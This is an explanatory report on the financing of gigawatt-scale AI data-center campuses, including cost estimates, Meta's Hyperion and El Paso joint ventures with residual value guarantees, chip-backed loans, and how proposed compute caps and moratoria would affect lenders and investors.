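# How gigawatt AI campuses are financed, and who would lose money under a compute cap

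## What a gigawatt campus costs and what a compute cap would limit

A gigawatt AI campus is a single site of data centers (buildings full of computer servers) that draws about one billion watts of electricity or more. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear power plant. Technology companies build these campuses to train AI models (the long computation that produces a model) and to run the finished models for customers. Quartz (2026) reported that the research group Epoch AI expected five campuses of this size to come online during 2026, each under a different operator. Colossus 2 in Memphis was expected to be the fastest built, and its owner, Elon Musk's company xAI, aimed to bring it to a gigawatt in twelve months.

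A gigawatt AI campus costs tens of billions of dollars, and much of that money now comes from lenders and investors outside the technology companies. Legislators and AI researchers have proposed compute caps, which are legal or treaty limits on AI computing. An investor's loss under a cap would depend on what the cap limits and on the investor's place in the order of repayment.

### What the money buys

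Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a typical campus costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. About $30 billion of that goes on IT hardware, mostly AI chips and the servers and networks around them. The other $14 billion pays for land, the building shell, construction labor, and mechanical and electrical equipment. Most of the non-chip money goes into the systems that bring in electricity, distribute it, back it up during outages and cool the equipment, according to Groww's *Everything that is built around the chips*.

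Published costs range from about $11 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, mainly because some totals leave out the chips. Groww's figure for 2026, $11.3 million per megawatt ($11.3 billion per gigawatt), excludes computing equipment. The brokerage Bernstein included everything and estimated $35 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein based its estimate on one rack, or cabinet, of Nvidia's GB200 chips, with $3.4 million for the computing hardware and $2.5 million for the physical infrastructure that supports it. For a gigawatt, that comes to about $20 billion for hardware and $15 billion for infrastructure.

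Estimates for the building and its systems are fairly close, at $11 billion to $15 billion. The main disagreement is over the cost of the chips. Nvidia, which sells them, puts the total at $50–60 billion, which Bernstein attributed to the company looking ahead to future generations of hardware. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* gives a headline figure slightly below that range for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newer platform.

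Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt counts only the power that reaches the servers. Cooling and power losses raise the site's draw from the grid by about 14 percent in Epoch's modeling, so the same campus costs about $39 billion per gigawatt of total site power.

The split between chips and buildings matters more than the total, because the two age at very different speeds. In its model of a one-gigawatt site, Epoch AI converts each purchase into a yearly cost by multiplying the price by a capital recovery factor:

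r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the yearly cost of capital and n is the useful life in years. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for buildings. Multiplying the $30 billion and $14 billion above by these factors gives a yearly capital cost of $7.2 billion for servers and networks and $1.8 billion for the rest. Servers and networks are 68 percent of the purchase price but 80 percent of the yearly capital cost.

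Epoch AI's own total for the site, including running costs, is about $8.5 billion a year, slightly lower because the model uses different price inputs. The total depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful, rising to about $13 billion with a three-year life and falling to about $7 billion with a seven-year life. Campuses of this size are too new for anyone to know from experience how long their chips will stay useful.

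Electricity is a small part of a campus's cost. Under the model's assumptions (8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, servers running at 71 percent of capacity), it costs roughly $600 million a year. An owner forced by law to switch the servers off would save that sum and some maintenance, but would still bear nearly all of the capital cost.

### Why company cash no longer covers it

The largest builders are the hyperscalers, the handful of companies that run computing at global scale: Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Until recently they paid for data centers out of operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investing. Epoch AI found from the five companies' securities filings that capital spending was growing at about 70 percent a year and operating cash flow at about 23 percent, as The Decoder reported in *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. At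 those rates the ratio of spending to cash flow rises by 38 percent a year, and the trend line for spending passed the one for cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

That crossing point is an extrapolation, and the five companies differ a good deal. Amazon's operating cash flow rose 30 percent to $148.5 billion over the twelve months to the end of March 2026, but its free cash flow, what remains after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion, according to The Next Web (2026). Spending plans kept growing after March, and Wall Street's consensus for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

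All five companies are profitable, and all but Oracle hold large cash reserves. But they want to build faster than their own earnings allow, so they have turned to outside funding. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon sold bonds. FactSet (2026) describes a shift across the group toward debt, share sales and large leases.

### Who absorbs losses first

Outside money comes as either equity or debt. Equity is ownership, and equity investors get whatever is left after everyone else has been paid, which may be a great deal or nothing. Debt is a loan with agreed interest and a repayment date. Lenders can agree that senior lenders are paid before junior ones. The capital stack is all of this funding ranked by who is paid first, with those at the bottom taking losses first.

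Take an invented campus that costs $14 billion without its chips. Senior lenders put in $9 billion, junior lenders $3 billion and the owners $2 billion. Suppose the owners later have to sell, and ignore interest. The sale price determines what each group gets back:

| Sale price | Senior lenders (lent $9B) | Junior lenders (lent $3B) | Owners (put in $2B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16B | $9B | $3B | $4B |
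| $13B | $9B | $3B | $1B |
| $10B | $9B | $1B | $0 |
| $7B | $7B | $0 | $0 |

A 14 percent fall in value, to $12 billion, wipes out the owners' investment. The senior lenders lose nothing until the value has fallen by more than 36 percent, but in exchange they don't share in any gain. If the campus sells for $16 billion, the owners double their money and the lenders get back what they lent. Projects can borrow much more than their owners put in because insurers and pension funds mostly want the senior position.

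Contracts can change this order. For instance, a tenant may promise to cover part of a fall in value, which shifts that part of the loss from the owners and lenders to the tenant. Meta has made such a promise at Hyperion, its campus in Louisiana, most of which belongs to outside investors.

### What a cap could limit

"Compute cap" covers at least four policies. A government could limit the computation in a single training run, the size or power of one site (a facility cap), or the total stock of AI chips in a country or the world. It could also stop new construction and leave existing sites alone. These policies would affect a campus very differently, and proposals for some are further along than for others.

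Draft treaties usually cap the size of training runs, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on a computer). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring by the treaty's authorities, and smaller ones would need neither.

Bernstein's prices imply about 5,900 racks per gigawatt, with 72 chips in each. If every chip sustains 10^15 operations a second, a rough but reasonable assumption, the whole campus would reach the prohibited level in about forty minutes. The rule would end the use of the campus for training at anything like full scale. The campus could still run existing models, and any income from that would be available to pay its investors.

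Two earlier texts also proposed international limits on AI computing. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons to draft a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposed an international agency that would agree computation limits with its member states. The limits would then take legal force in those states, and chips would report their usage directly to the agency. A lender could at least price a numerical limit written into a treaty, whereas an agency might tighten its limit halfway through a twenty-year loan. No government has adopted any of the three proposals, and as of December 2026 there is no binding international cap on AI computing.

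A limit on the total chip stock is the least developed of the four, and the 2025 draft comes closest to proposing one. Its parties would locate existing AI chips, consolidate them in monitored facilities and track new production. Outside those facilities, nobody could gather more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip that was standard a few years ago. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need around five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the rule would prevent anyone from slowly completing a banned training run in secret. The draft doesn't cap how many chips may exist, but tracking production would be a first step toward limiting it.

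Maine nearly enacted a temporary facility cap. Its bill LD 307 would have banned data centers larger than 20 megawatts, a fiftieth of a gigawatt, until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026. She supported a moratorium and would have signed the bill if it had exempted one $550 million project at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay, according to *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307* (Office of Governor Janet Mills). That project was already under contract and held several permits. On April 29 the House voted 72 to 65 on the bill, well short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto (Budion 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto*).

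The $550 million figure for the Jay project probably leaves out most of the chips. At Epoch AI's all-in price, that sum buys only about 12 megawatts, and a project that small would have fallen below the bill's threshold and needed no exemption.

The strongest proposed halt on construction is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on March 25. The bill would cover sites far smaller than a gigawatt. It applies to any site where developers build or run AI models at scale, and to any site above 20 megawatts with high-power racks or liquid cooling. It counts connected sites under common control as one, so an owner could not avoid the moratorium by dividing a campus into parcels.

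From the day of enactment, construction or upgrading could not "commence or proceed". The word "proceed" matters to investors because it would stop half-built campuses as well as planned ones. The ban on upgrading may matter even more, because the bill doesn't define the term and its definition of a data center includes the server racks. On a strict reading, an operating campus could not replace its aging chips with better ones, so the halt on building would gradually limit the computing power of existing sites too.

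The halt would have no set end date. It would last until Congress passed laws providing for federal approval of AI products before release, protection against job losses, and a share of the industry's wealth for the public. Those laws would also have to guarantee that new data centers do not raise electricity bills and that affected communities can reject them, and one of the laws would have to expressly end the moratorium. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. It would require the Energy Department to publish quarterly reports on "all financial vehicles" involved in each site's operation, which would disclose much information that is now private.

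Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Both versions went to committee, and LegiScan's entry for the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists the House version as pending there.

New York has gone further than Congress. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a halt of up to a year on new large data centers, the first statewide moratorium in the country. ABC7 Los Angeles' *New York to impose country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) reports that the stated purpose was to give the state time to write rules protecting the environment and the power grid. The halt affects a developer with a site in New York the same way as one ordered over the dangers of advanced AI would.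 The headline of Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the halted development at $10 billion, which is less than a quarter of the full cost of one gigawatt campus.

The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the U.S. House, fits none of the four types neatly. The public summary, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), covers safety frameworks, incident reporting and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. The bill bears on campuses through a power it would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the center could make companies set and keep to bounds on how fast capabilities grow, or "on inputs to the development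 of frontier models".

Computing power is the obvious input, and the office could presumably use its authority to limit a company's training runs, or perhaps its chips, without another vote in Congress. As of December 4, 2026, the act was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage. By comparison, xAI gave itself 12 months to bring Colossus 2 to a gigawatt.

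## Special-purpose vehicles, leases and value guarantees: how Meta's Hyperion is financed

Meta began building Hyperion on its own in rural Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2025 it moved the campus into a joint venture, gave up 80 percent of the venture to funds managed by the private investment firm Blue Owl Capital, and agreed to rent all of the buildings once construction ends. Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Blue Owl Seal $30 Billion Private Capital Deal for AI* (2025) describes the financing as the largest private capital deal on record.

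This arrangement lets Meta use a two-gigawatt campus without putting the construction debt on its own balance sheet. In return, Meta has promised to cover certain declines in the campus's value if it stops renting.

### How the money went in

A special-purpose vehicle (SPV) is a company set up to own one project and borrow against it. It is legally separate from its sponsors, so its lenders can normally claim only the project's assets and any payments other companies have contracted to make.

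A joint venture owns the Hyperion campus, and Meta holds 20 percent of the venture. According to a news report reposted on longform.social, a holding company called Beignet Investor owns the other 80 percent for the Blue Owl funds and sold the bonds. Some accounts, including findvalue23 in *Study*, instead describe Meta as a part-owner of Beignet. The news report's version fits the figures better, since Meta is paying its 20 percent of the construction costs separately.

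Meta contributed land and half-finished buildings worth $4.30 billion after liabilities, according to its annual report, as quoted in InvestSkill's *META 10-K Deep Dive*. Meta (2025) announced that the Blue Owl funds put in about $7 billion in cash and that the venture then paid Meta about $3 billion. The exact payment was $2.554 billion, according to the cash-flow data in edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc*.

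The $2.55 billion payment returned part of the $4.30 billion that Meta had already put into the venture, and was not a profit. Meta had built more than its share before the deal, and the payment reduced its stake to $1.75 billion, which is 20 percent of the $8.75 billion that the two sides then had in the venture. MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026) describes the payment as Meta recovering its whole upfront cost, but that $1.75 billion was still in the venture.

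Both sides agreed to fund the rest in the same 80/20 proportion. Meta estimates the total development cost at about $27 billion, which covers the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. The campus in the deal is 2.064 gigawatts, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*. The cost is therefore about $13 billion per gigawatt, similar to other estimates for a campus without its chips.

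Beignet sold $27.3 billion of bonds privately to a small group of large institutions. The bond manager PIMCO originally held about $18 billion of them, according to InforCapital, and BlackRock bought more than $3 billion, according to MTS. The bonds pay 6.581 percent a year and repay principal in installments until they mature on May 30, 2049. (CreditSights' *Convergence or Collision* gives the rate as 6.681 percent, apparently a typo.) S&P, the only agency to rate the bonds, gave them an A+, one step below Meta's own rating.

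Meta also took on much of the construction risk. According to findvalue23, whose account draws on S&P's report, Meta must start paying full rent in June 2029 even if the buildings are late, although it gets credits for this later. It also covers any cost overrun beyond 105 percent of the budget. On a $27 billion budget, the venture's partners would share roughly the first $1.4 billion of overruns and Meta would pay the rest.

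### Why the published figures disagree

Press reports of the deal give totals of $23 billion, $27 billion and nearly $30 billion. The figures differ mostly because they count money raised or spent by different companies.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $27.3 billion | Bonds that Beignet sold |
| About $2.5 billion | Equity raised alongside the bonds |
| $23 billion | The Blue Owl side's total contribution to the venture |
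| About $7 billion | The opening cash payment from the Blue Owl side |
| $5.76 billion | Meta's total contribution to the venture |
| About $27 billion | Meta's estimate of the development cost |

The bonds and equity total $29.8 billion, which Bloomberg Law reported as "almost $30 billion". Global Finance's *The New Power Of Private Credit* gives the figures of $23 billion and $5.76 billion, which are split almost exactly 80/20 and total $28.8 billion, slightly more than Meta's rounded estimate of the cost.

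Beignet raised $29.8 billion, $6.8 billion more than its $23 billion contribution, most likely to cover interest before the venture collects any rent. Interest on the bonds is about $1.8 billion a year, and rent doesn't start until June 2029, more than three and a half years after the bond sale. Interest over that period comes to about $6.5 billion. Fees and reserves would add to the amount needed, and earnings on the unspent cash would reduce it.

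Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter values the company's stake in the venture at $2.37 billion and implies about $3.3 billion of funding still to come. The total, about $5.7 billion, is very close to Global Finance's figure for Meta's side.

If the equity was about $2.5 billion, at least $4.5 billion of Blue Owl's $7 billion "cash contribution" came from the bondholders. Equity was about 8 percent of what Beignet raised, which gave lenders little protection against losses. The bonds received a high rating because of Meta's promises.

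### Why the lease runs for four years

Meta's leases begin in 2029 and run for four years, and Meta can renew them for a total of up to 20 years. Rent for the first term is about $12.31 billion across the campus, or $3.1 billion a year.

First leases on data centers used to run for 10 to 15 years, according to *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026) in IFR, a capital markets trade publication. IFR attributes the shorter terms of newer leases to fears that chips will quickly become obsolete and doubts about whether AI will be profitable. Meta similarly says its own leases are short for flexibility. It can leave if it needs less computing in 2033 or needs it somewhere else.

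A short lease also keeps the reported liability small. Once a lease begins, US accounting rules require the tenant to record the present value of the rent it has committed to pay. The tenant includes rent for a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew. The table shows the size of this effect, assuming rent stays at its first-term average and an illustrative 5 percent discount rate.

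| Committed term | Total rent | Liability when the lease begins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $12 billion | $11 billion |
| 15 years | $46 billion | $32 billion |
| 20 years | $62 billion | $38 billion |

So Meta may pay the same rent over 20 years as it would under a 20-year lease, while initially recording less than a third of the liability.

The short lease is a serious problem for lenders. Four years of rent is less than half of what Beignet borrowed, before any interest. With a 20-year lease, lenders could rely on Meta's rent until the bonds were repaid. If Meta left in 2033, the venture would have to find another tenant for two gigawatts of data centers in rural Louisiana, or sell them.

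Few lenders would accept that risk at the interest rate of A+ debt, so Meta added a guarantee. Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that the guarantee was decisive in setting off a bidding war among lenders.

### The residual value guarantee

A residual value guarantee (RVG) is a tenant's promise to pay the owner any shortfall if the property is worth less than a set threshold when the lease ends. At Hyperion the most that Meta could owe on a building is:

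payment = max(0, threshold − fair value)

If the building is worth more than the threshold, the payment is zero. The thresholds for the whole campus start at about $28 billion and decline over time. The guarantee applies only if Meta ends or declines to renew a lease and "certain other conditions" hold, but Meta's filing doesn't list those conditions. According to MTS, the full schedule of thresholds is in documents that only qualified bond buyers can see.

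In an ordinary non-renewal, Meta might decide in 2033 that it no longer wants the campus and let every lease lapse. Suppose, using invented numbers for the later values, that the thresholds have fallen to $25 billion by then and an appraiser values the campus at $19 billion. Meta pays the $6 billion difference, which leaves the venture with $25 billion in property and cash. If Beignet repays its bonds in level installments from 2029, it still owes about $24 billion. If the appraiser had valued the campus at $26 billion, Meta would have paid nothing.

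The bondholders' share of that $25 billion would depend on how the venture divides money between Beignet and Meta's 20 percent stake. But the guarantee seems to be sized to protect lenders. According to MTS, the JPMorgan strategist Michael Cembalest found that the threshold stays above the outstanding debt throughout.

If Meta renews its lease every time, it will pay rent for five four-year terms, from June 1, 2029 to May 31, 2049, one day after the bonds mature. Its renewal decisions fall in 2033, 2037, 2041 and 2045, all within the guarantee, which covers the first 16 years. At each date, Meta either commits to another four years of rent or becomes liable for any shortfall.

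Meta's filing sets a separate threshold for each property, which can increase what Meta owes. Suppose Meta leaves two buildings with thresholds of $2.5 billion each, and one is worth $3 billion and the other $1.9 billion. Their combined value is only $100 million below the combined threshold, but Meta owes $600 million on the second building because the first building's surplus doesn't offset the shortfall. But Meta can also give up some buildings and keep the rest.

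Meta has sold the venture something close to a put option, which is a right to sell an asset at a fixed price. The venture keeps the gain if data centers rise in value, but if they fall in value and Meta wants to leave, Meta bears most of the loss. If a government limits the campus, rather than Meta choosing to leave, the outcome depends on further terms.

### Why the debt is not on Meta's balance sheet

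An obligation is off-balance-sheet when accounting rules don't require a company to list it among its own debts. Several rules keep different parts of Hyperion off Meta's balance sheet.

Whether Meta must include the campus and the borrowing behind it in its own accounts depends on whether it controls the Hyperion venture. The venture is a variable interest entity, a type of company for which the share of ownership doesn't determine who controls it. A company must include such an entity in its accounts if it both has a large enough stake in the entity's gains or losses and directs the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance.

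Meta manages the construction of Hyperion and will manage the property. But it argues in its Form 10-Q that the most important decisions concern remarketing the campus, which means negotiating with future tenants and selling buildings. Meta says it has no power over those decisions and therefore leaves the venture out of its accounts.

Meta will not record the rent as a liability until the leases begin in 2029. It has to record a liability for the guarantee only if a payment is probable. Meta says it isn't and has recorded none. Under this test, a payment that isn't probable is recorded as zero, whatever its expected cost. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that Meta leaves, and an 80 percent chance that the campus is then worth less than the guaranteed amount. The chance of a payment is 24 percent. If the average payment were $8 billion, the guarantee would have an expected cost of $1.9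 billion, but Meta would record no liability because a 24 percent chance isn't "probable".

In the notes to its accounts, Meta puts its maximum exposure to loss at $45.99 billion as of March 31, 2026. That consists of its stake, its remaining share of construction costs, the first-term rent and the full $28 billion threshold. Meta would lose all of it only if it paid for the campus and the campus turned out to be worth nothing. The threshold would also have fallen by the time Meta could choose not to renew the lease, so the figure is a poor guide to the likely loss.

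Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the treatment but named it a critical audit matter, a label for the judgments an auditor found hardest. EY called the decision "especially challenging" because it had to judge which activities matter most and who directs them. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) explains that the label doesn't qualify the auditor's approval, but argues that investors should read it as a sign that the decision was borderline. The column also asks how a deal can be off the balance sheet "while being so clearly on risk".

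Moody's, a rating agency that did not rate the bonds, criticized the deal more broadly in February 2026. Its analyst David Gonzales told IFR that the accounting was "not in line with the expected economics of this transaction". Moody's called company disclosures about such deals opaque and said it was ready to add the missing obligations to its own measure of a company's debt.

S&P acknowledged that a site so important to the tenant's business would normally be treated as the tenant's own, but it left the debt out of Meta's because it judged Meta's freedom to leave to be real enough. It also counts none of the guarantee as debt, because an outside appraisal valued the campus well above the guarantee's threshold. S&P said it would keep watching that gap and could change its view. Beignet had hired S&P to assess the deal, as bond issuers usually do.

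The two agencies are partly answering different questions. Meta's accounting may well comply with the rules, as EY concluded, and still be a poor guide to who bears the risk. To keep everything off its balance sheet, Meta has to maintain that it might well leave the site and that it probably won't owe anything if it does. Both could be true if Meta moved to a newer site while demand for computing was strong, because other tenants would then take its place.

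But the most obvious reason for Meta to leave is that it needs much less computing than it expected. Other companies would probably need less too, so a campus built for AI would sell for less. S&P's appraisal is weak evidence of the sale price in that case, because it assumes conditions in which Meta would probably want to stay.

Investors seem to have treated the bonds mostly as loans to Meta. The bonds soon traded above 110 cents on the dollar, according to InforCapital. At 110, they yielded roughly 5.6 percent, assuming equal principal repayments from 2029. Meta's own bonds due in 2053 yield 5.44 percent, according to findvalue23. A buyer at 110 was therefore earning very little extra for the risk that Meta's promises would fall short.

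The original price was high for Meta, which ultimately covers the interest through its rent. Findvalue23 estimates that the debt would cost Meta about $6.5 billion more over its life than ordinary Meta bonds, assuming the whole $27 billion stays outstanding until 2049. The extra cost is closer to $5 billion if the calculation allows for repayments and uses the full gap between the two yields. Meta was willing to pay that for flexibility and to keep the debt separate, although IFR points out that it doesn't appear to be short of borrowing capacity.

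### The same design at El Paso

IFR doubted that Hyperion could serve as a template, because another auditor might reject such a borderline judgment. Five months later, Meta used nearly the same design again. On July 28, 2026, Meta (2026) announced a venture with BlackRock to own a one-gigawatt campus under construction in El Paso, Texas.

| | Hyperion | El Paso |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of 80 percent | Funds managed by Blue Owl | Funds managed by BlackRock |
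| Capacity | 2.06 gigawatts | 1 gigawatt |
| Development cost | About $27 billion | About $14 billion |
| Debt | $27.3 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Partner's opening cash | About $7 billion | About $4.9 billion |
| Payment to Meta | $2.55 billion | About $1 billion |
| Lease | 4 years, renewable to 20 | 4 years, renewable to 20 |
| Starting guarantee threshold | About $28 billion | About $13 billion |
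| Years the guarantee covers | First 16 | First 16 |
| Expected start | 2029 | 2028 |

Meta confirmed in its announcement that the payment it receives is meant to bring the partners' stakes to 80/20. Meta is contributing land and unfinished buildings worth about $2.3 billion, again more than a fifth of the opening total.

In both deals, Meta appears to be guaranteeing enough value to cover the loans, whatever the buildings cost. The guarantee's starting threshold is 3 percent above the debt at Hyperion and 4 percent above it at El Paso. Compared with the development cost, the threshold is slightly higher at Hyperion but about 7 percent lower at El Paso.

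El Paso's debt also exceeds BlackRock's $11.2 billion share of the development cost, but by a smaller proportion than at Hyperion. This is consistent with part of the borrowing being used to pay interest during construction, since El Paso should start earning rent sooner.

IFR's doubt still applies to other companies. Meta was repeating a structure that its auditor had already accepted, and it did not state in its announcement how it would account for the new venture. But Moody's criticism evidently did not deter Meta or BlackRock. BlackRock had bought Hyperion's bonds, and its funds now took the owner's position in the new venture.

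### Hyperion's growth to five gigawatts

In July 2026 Meta raised its planned infrastructure spending in Louisiana from the original $10 billion to $50 billion, for a five-gigawatt campus, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center*. Stan (2026), in *Meta’s Hyperion data centre hits $50bn and splits a town*, puts the total at more than $50 billion. The whole site should be complete in 2036, according to 李, in *Meta再砸400亿美元，加码路易斯安那州数据中心*.

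The total probably leaves out a lot of the cost. At the 2025 deal's price of $13 billion per gigawatt, five gigawatts would cost about $65 billion before chips. Bloomberg reported in May that Meta planned to spend roughly another $200 billion on chips for the site, according to 金融界's *Meta追加400亿美元扩建海伯利安数据中心，算力拟提至5GW* (2026). Meta has not confirmed that figure, which is somewhat higher than the $150 billion implied by Epoch AI's price for servers and networks.

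It is much less clear who will pay for the expansion. The 2025 venture committed its partners to about $27 billion, which leaves at least $23 billion of the new total to find. Meta could pay for the rest from its own cash and bonds, or bring in outside owners again. Its headline figure doesn't show which, because such figures can exceed Meta's own share of the cost. Meta describes El Paso as an investment of "over $10 billion from Meta", although its fifth of the development cost there is only $2.8 billion.

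A second Hyperion venture may first show up in Meta's accounts. Before the 2025 deal, Meta reclassified the land and unfinished buildings as held for sale. In March 2026 it did the same with $1.48 billion of other data center assets, which it said it expected to contribute to a joint development with a third party within a year. The El Paso deal followed in July.

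## Private credit, bonds and chip-backed loans

Private credit means loans and bonds that a borrower places directly with investment funds, insurers and other institutions instead of selling them on a public market. Hyperion's bonds, which depend on Meta's promises, are an example. Most AI campus developers are far smaller than Meta. They borrow from banks, private lenders and public bond markets, and they usually have to borrow against someone else's promise, most often a customer's.

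Lenders want to know whether the customer can pay, how long its contract runs, and what would allow it to end the contract early.

### Construction loans for the Stargate sites

At several sites in Stargate, OpenAI's data center program, Oracle rents a campus from a developer, fills it with chips and sells the computing power to OpenAI. The developer pays for the building with a construction loan, which banks pay out in stages as work proceeds. The developer normally plans to repay this loan with longer-term borrowing once the tenant has moved in.

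Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that about twenty banks were lending roughly $18 billion for a Stargate campus in New Mexico. The parties have not published the loan agreement, but the collateral in such loans is usually the unfinished site and the developer's rights under the lease. A half-built data center is worth little without its tenant, so the banks are relying mainly on Oracle to pay rent, and Oracle is relying on OpenAI to pay for the computing.

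In September 2026 Oracle sent a force majeure notice over delays at a large New Mexico project, most likely the same campus, according to 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026). A force majeure clause excuses a company from an obligation when events outside its control prevent the company from meeting it. Oracle wanted to postpone its payments during the delay.

A delay like this is expensive because the developer owes interest whether or not the building is finished. On an $18 billion loan at an assumed 7 percent, six months of interest would come to $630 million, with no rent to cover it. Meta took on that risk at Hyperion.

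The notice made lenders more worried about contracts that let customers leave. One hedge fund told reporters that it had rejected a data center deal because a party to the contract could leave if the project ran more than three months late. A partner at a large law firm had seen deals that let the computing customer leave after a 180-day delay.

A legal halt on construction could easily last longer than that. New York's moratorium may run for a year. Whether a government order counts as a delay depends on the wording of each contract. If it does, the lenders could lose their tenant just as the building work stops.

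### Loans secured on chips and customer contracts

The developer of a Stargate site borrows against a building. A neocloud, which buys AI chips and rents out their computing power, can also borrow against the chips. CoreWeave, one of the best-known neoclouds, had $35.6 billion of debt at the end of June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026).

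On August 10, 2026, CoreWeave arranged a $2.6 billion loan through a special-purpose vehicle, with JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG as lead arrangers. CoreWeave can draw the money in stages as it buys equipment for its customers. The collateral is the computing hardware and the customers' contracts to use it. The interest rate is 5.5 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark based on the cost of overnight dollar loans. Moody's rated the loan Ba2 and Fitch rated it BB+, both slightly below investment grade.

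*The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) points out that the August loan lasts about five years, but the contracts behind it last only about three on average. In CoreWeave's earlier loans of this type, the contracts ran until the debt matured, so lenders only had to judge whether the customers would pay. In the August loan, they also have to judge what three-year-old chips will earn in years four and five.

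If CoreWeave repays the loan in five equal yearly installments, it will still owe about $1.04 billion when the average contract ends. The credit agreement allows CoreWeave to renew the contracts or rent the chips to other customers, subject to undisclosed criteria. Those criteria could matter a great deal under a compute cap, because a customer that could no longer train large models might not renew.

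In May, CoreWeave had borrowed $3.1 billion with the same two ratings, at 4.5 percentage points above SOFR. Global Data Center Hub interprets the extra percentage point charged in August as the first visible market price for the risk that chips lose their value after the contracts end.

With equal repayments, the extra point would cost CoreWeave about $78 million over the life of the loan, or 7.5 percent of the $1.04 billion still outstanding after three years. This amount would compensate lenders for a one-in-four chance of losing 30 percent of that balance, ignoring the timing of the payments.

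But the two-year gap probably doesn't explain the full percentage point. By August, investors were already asking for more interest on AI debt in general. The May loan also depended on two large customers without investment-grade ratings, while the August loan depends on a wider group that CoreWeave hasn't named. A wider group should be safer if its members are equally creditworthy, but outsiders can't check whether they are.

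In March CoreWeave borrowed $8.5 billion against computing hardware and a customer contract, and Moody's rated the loan A3, four steps above junk. Loans backed by similar hardware have received very different ratings, which suggests that lenders value the chips mainly for the contract payments they earn, and only secondarily for their resale value.

### Bonds that rest on a larger company's guarantee

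Several companies that used to specialize in mining bitcoin have turned to AI because they already own sites with large power connections. Their credit is weak, so they often need a richer company to support their borrowing.

TeraWulf, one of them, formed a joint venture with Fluidstack, an AI cloud company, to build a campus in Abernathy, Texas. In December 2025 the venture sold $1.3 billion of bonds that pay 7.25 percent and mature in 2030, according to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Joint Venture Completes $1.3 Billion Senior Secured Notes Offering* (2025). The bonds are senior, secured by pledged assets, and cover only part of the construction cost.

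Fluidstack is also the tenant, and few lenders would have relied on a young company's rent alone. TeraWulf had announced in October 2025 that Google would guarantee about $1.3 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations. Google would have to pay only if Fluidstack failed to pay its rent. As at Hyperion, the guarantee is about as large as the debt.

A guarantee of rent protects bondholders less than a guarantee of the bonds themselves. Rent is normally due only once there is a usable building, so if a project never opened, bondholders might have less protection than they would expect from Google's backing. How much less depends on the guarantee's conditions.

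Nvidia has proposed something similar on a much larger scale, announcing partnerships with six investment firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and Blackstone, to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. Nvidia offered to support up to 25 percent of residual value. According to Ad Valorem's *QTS Cuts Its AI Debt Sale By About 60%* (2026), an AI-generated digest of Bloomberg and other reports, some customers and financial partners pressed for more support. The financing platform had not completed any loans by mid-November.

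These guarantees move risk to companies that can bear it, but only a few companies can. According to 金融界, Tucker Roberts, an analyst at the trading firm Citadel Securities, said the difficulty may now be finding buyers who want still more risk that depends on the same few companies, rather than finding strong companies to support the debt. Losses could also come at the same time, because a sharp fall in demand for computing would lead many tenants to default or leave at once.

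Many developers borrow without an investment-grade rating, with or without a guarantee. According to MATR's *Nearly 50% Of 2026 Data Center Bonds Are Junk Bonds. Here’s Why* (2026), they and the neoclouds raised $37 billion for US data centers between January and late October 2026 by selling junk bonds (also called high-yield bonds), which are rated below investment grade. That was more than four times the 2025 total.

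### Bonds backed by data center rents

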